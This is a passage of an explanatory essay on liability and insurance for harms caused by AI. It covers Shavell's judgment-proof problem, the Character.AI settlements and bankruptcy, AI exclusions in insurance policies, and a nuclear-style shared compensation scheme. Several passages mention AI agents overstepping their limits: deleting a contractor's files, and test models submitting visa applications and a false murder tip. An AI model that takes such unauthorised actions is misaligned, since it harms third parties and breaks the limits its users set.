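No comparable study of AI companies exists, only individual cases that are hard to interpret. Megan Garcia, the mother in the Character.AI case, sued in October 2024. A year later the company said it had barred minors from its platform, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*. The lawsuit may have caused the change, but regulators and newspapers were also pressing the company.

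AI companies also change their behaviour without having to pay damages. Anthropic limited its test models' access to live websites after the visa applications and the false murder tip, though no court had ordered it to pay anyone. Publicity and the threat of regulation may have been enough to prompt the change.

Researchers could measure the effect of liability more directly by studying the European Union's new product rules, because products already on sale generally stay under the old ones. They could check whether developers rushed releases before the start date, and whether developers later released new agents more slowly, or with more safeguards, in Europe than elsewhere.

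### A firm with $10 million and an accident costing $100 million

A company can't lose more than it has. Shavell, the economist who compared negligence with strict liability, analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the firm expects to pay only 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. Others bear the remaining $900,000, so the firm has no financial reason to take it into account.

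Now suppose the firm can take a precaution that halves the chance of the accident. This prevents $500,000 of expected harm a year, so the precaution is worth taking if it costs less than that per year. The next table shows what the firm does at three prices, assuming a court would consider it careless to skip the precaution.

| Yearly cost of the precaution | Under strict liability | Under negligence |
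|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | Takes it | Takes it |
| $80,000 | Skips it | Takes it |
| $300,000 | Skips it | Skips it |

Under strict liability, the precaution reduces what the firm expects to pay from $100,000 to $50,000, so the firm won't spend more than $50,000 on it. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing, so it saves $100,000. Negligence can therefore make a poor firm more careful than strict liability does, although the firm's victims get nothing if the accident happens anyway. Negligence loses this advantage when nobody could have foreseen the boundary.

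Insurance could solve the problem, but the firm has no reason to buy enough of it. Full cover would cost at least $1 million a year but save the firm only an expected $100,000. If the law required full cover and the insurer halved the premium for firms that took the precaution, the precaution would save the firm $500,000 in premiums, so the firm would take it even if it cost $300,000. The insurer would have to check that the firm had taken it. A firm that couldn't afford the premium would have to close or do something less risky, which might stop a trial with valuable lessons for others.

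For an accident on the scale of the file case, the risk that a company can't pay the damages it owes mostly concerns start-ups and small deployers, since a large developer can easily pay $40,000. In a catastrophe, every AI company might be unable to pay.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI is the best-known AI developer to have failed while people said its product had harmed them. Its chatbots mostly talk rather than act, so the case doesn't involve an agent crossing an unstated boundary, but the claimants face the same difficulty in collecting money.

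In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability (Fortune, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). There is no public record of how much the families have received, if anything, or which company paid.

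Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12 with more than $50 million in debt (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). On November 4 the court approved the auction rules and a $20 million opening bid from Disney. The winning bidders were a company called Smirks and Pangs, which offered over $32 million for the platform, and Disney, which offered $20 million for a licence and some other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The court has not yet approved a sale, and a judge is due to consider both bids on December 7 and 8.

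The two bids together roughly match the $50 million in debt, but creditors will probably have less than that to share. Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)). In August, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At that rate, it would lose over $20 million between filing for bankruptcy and closing the sales, which is planned for about December 31. Secured lenders and bankruptcy lawyers normally get paid before people with injury claims. If, say, $10 million were left for $100 million of ordinary claims, a family owed $1 million would receive $100,000.

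*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) explains that Character.ai wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If the court agrees, injured people will generally have to claim against the sale proceeds, not the new owner, even though the new owner will run the same platform. People who haven't yet sued may not find out in time. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* that the company planned to inform users through blog posts and links in the app, not by mail. A former user who deleted the app might see neither. In 2016, a federal appeals court in New York refused to let a sale of this kind wipe out claims over faulty ignition switches by General Motors car owners who hadn't received proper notice. That ruling doesn't bind the court in Delaware, but injured users could cite it.

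Some families may do better because they also sued Google, which paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that brought Character.AI's founders back to work for it. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company, but not those against a solvent company sued alongside it. Most victims of a small developer won't have another solvent company to sue. Any liability insurance Character.AI bought could also pay claims, but the amount of coverage isn't public.

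Liability was not the main cause of Character.AI's collapse. The chief executive cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) puts its computing costs at $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month.

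### What insurers cover

Most businesses have general liability insurance, which pays when the business is legally responsible for an injury or property damage. Standard American policies don't count electronic data as property, so in the file case the firm's general policy would probably not cover the contractor's $40,000 loss, whether an agent or an employee had deleted the files. A separate policy for professional mistakes or cyber incidents might cover it.

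Insurers have also begun to exclude AI by name. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional clauses that remove cover for harm arising from generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, code or other responses. An insurer that adopts them could refuse many claims over office agents. The navigation software in a delivery robot might fall outside the definition, so the pedestrian's claim could still be covered. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for some professional and directors' policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. Many other policies don't mention AI at all, which leaves the parties to argue about coverage after an accident.

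A few insurers sell specialist AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and newer companies, such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combine insurance with technical testing. Advertised limits are typically in the tens of millions of dollars, which is more than enough for a deleted folder but would cover only a small fraction of the losses from a major cyberattack. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims.

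An insurance policy that pays when a model's accuracy drops below an agreed level may not help when an agent crosses an unstated boundary. The agent could delete the contractor's files and still score as well as before, because nobody had put that boundary in the test. Under liability insurance, the insurer owes the contractor nothing if the law requires fault and nobody was at fault for clearing the cache in the variation on the file case.

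### Setting a price without a loss history

An insurer normally predicts next year's claims from past ones. If a new agent has done 10,000 tasks without an accident, its record is statistically consistent with a true accident rate of up to about three in 10,000. If the average accident costs $5,000, the expected loss could be between nothing and $1.50 a task. After a million tasks without an accident, the upper figure falls to 1.5 cents. But developers often update an agent before it has done a million tasks, and the old record may be of little use in predicting the new version's accident rate.

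Insurers fill the gap with judgement, based on claims for human mistakes and computer failures, tests of the particular system, and what the agent has permission to do. They start with low limits and one-year policies. They can offer a discount for a recycle bin or a spending cap, but it is uncertain whether they would check such precautions carefully. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers often do much less to prevent losses than their supporters assume.

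Harms are also harder to insure when firms share software, because one bad update can affect them all at once, as when an update made Waymo's whole fleet worse at stopping for school buses. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $40,000 loss, so that it expects to pay $400,000 a year. If the accidents are independent, the total will almost never exceed $1 million. But if all the firms use the same agent, and the losses come from a bad update that hits everyone about once in 100 years, the average is still $400,000 but the bill in the bad year is $40 million. Adding customers helps an insurer cope with independent accidents, but if they all use the same agent, it only makes the bad year more expensive.

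### Making insurance compulsory

In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would have required operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance and pay for harm without proof of fault. It suggested limits of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. The European Commission never proposed that law. Under such a law, the pedestrian could have claimed from an insured operator without proving a defect, if the delivery robot had counted as high-risk. The office agent probably wouldn't have counted, so the contractor would have had to rely on ordinary fault-based rules.

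A compulsory minimum also gives insurers a veto, because a firm that can't find cover can't operate. That may be sensible for a robot on a pavement, but insurers might refuse to cover an unfamiliar kind of agent because they lack data, and the trial that would have produced it would never take place. A government could provide cover for a few years, as the researcher Cristian Trout has proposed for AI risks that private insurers won't take, but it would need to charge more for riskier systems to avoid subsidising them.

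### How the nuclear industry shares the cost

In the 1950s, American companies wouldn't build nuclear power stations without protection from claims that could bankrupt them, and insurers had no accident data for setting premiums. Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now provides three layers of compensation.

1. Each large nuclear site must buy all the private liability insurance available, currently $500 million.
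2. If an accident costs more, every large reactor in the country contributes up to about $166 million, in yearly instalments, whoever caused it. With about 95 reactors, this brings the total to roughly $16 billion.
3. Above that amount the companies owe nothing. Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims, but hasn't committed any money in advance.

The operator's insurance also covers suppliers and designers, so victims don't have to work out which company to pursue. In the most serious accidents, operators must give up the defence that they were careful.

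After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers began paying evacuated families' living costs within days, and they eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. But regulators decided the accident wasn't serious enough for operators to lose their legal defences. About 2,000 people also claimed radiation had made them ill. Although money was available to pay claims, a federal court rejected theirs in 1996 for lack of adequate evidence of the cause.

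Suppose ten frontier AI developers each had to buy $500 million of insurance and promise up to $1 billion more after any member's disaster. If one of them caused $6 billion of harm, its insurer would pay the first $500 million and each of the ten would contribute $550 million. Victims could collect far more than from a single developer's policy. The scheme could pay at most $10.5 billion, about 1% of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and less if some members had already failed. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues for borrowing much of the nuclear model, including compulsory insurance and capped, no-fault liability that falls on the developer alone.

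The shared layer could also help developers learn from each other. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up a joint body to inspect one another's plants and circulate reports of mistakes, partly because an accident at one plant could hurt them all. An AI developer that owed a tenth of the shared cost of its competitors' disasters would have a similar reason to warn them about a dangerous failure. But it would bear only a tenth of the shared cost of its own disasters, so contributions would have to reflect each developer's record, as in a compensation fund. Reactors are also easier to count and license than AI models, which can be copied to another country in a few hours.

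The contractor and the pedestrian don't need any of this, because their losses would never reach the shared layer. The rule that one insurer answers for everybody involved would help them much more.

### Who might leave, grow or keep quiet

The implant study partly supports the fear that liability would drive away developers of open-weight models. DuPont left the market because a few cents of revenue couldn't justify a lawsuit, and a developer that gives its weights away may earn nothing from the deployer that causes an accident. If such developers left, small companies and researchers would lose the free models they rely on, much as implant makers lost their materials. However, Kahn reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has warned of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open models, though OpenAI competes with those models. A law like the one that protected implant suppliers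 would keep open models available by making the deployer liable for ordinary accidents. Victims would then be in the same position as Vitek's patients unless the deployer was insured.

Liability could also favour large companies. An audit and an insurance policy that together cost $500,000 a year take 5% of the revenue of a company earning $10 million, but 0.005% for one earning $10 billion. Premiums that rise with the number and riskiness of an agent's tasks would reduce small firms' disadvantage, and a public body could pay for their audits. However, small firms would also lose an advantage they shouldn't have. The firm in Shavell's problem can undercut a richer competitor partly because it expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm it causes.

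The temptation to hide incidents is harder to deal with. Confidential settlements also keep other developers and insurers from learning what went wrong and what it cost. Some evidence from medicine is encouraging. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, but openness clearly didn't cause a surge in lawsuits. An AI developer might be less willing to be this open, because a faulty agent may have harmed thousands of customers in the same way, while a hospital error usually hurts one patient.

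When liability is low, the people exposed to a risk subsidise the firm that creates it. In Shavell's example, the subsidy is $900,000 a year, but it appears in nobody's budget and most of those people will never know about it. Such subsidies are hard to measure, even for experts. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the nuclear liability cap was worth about $22 million a year per reactor, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. The difference depends largely on how likely a very large accident is, which is even less certain for AI.
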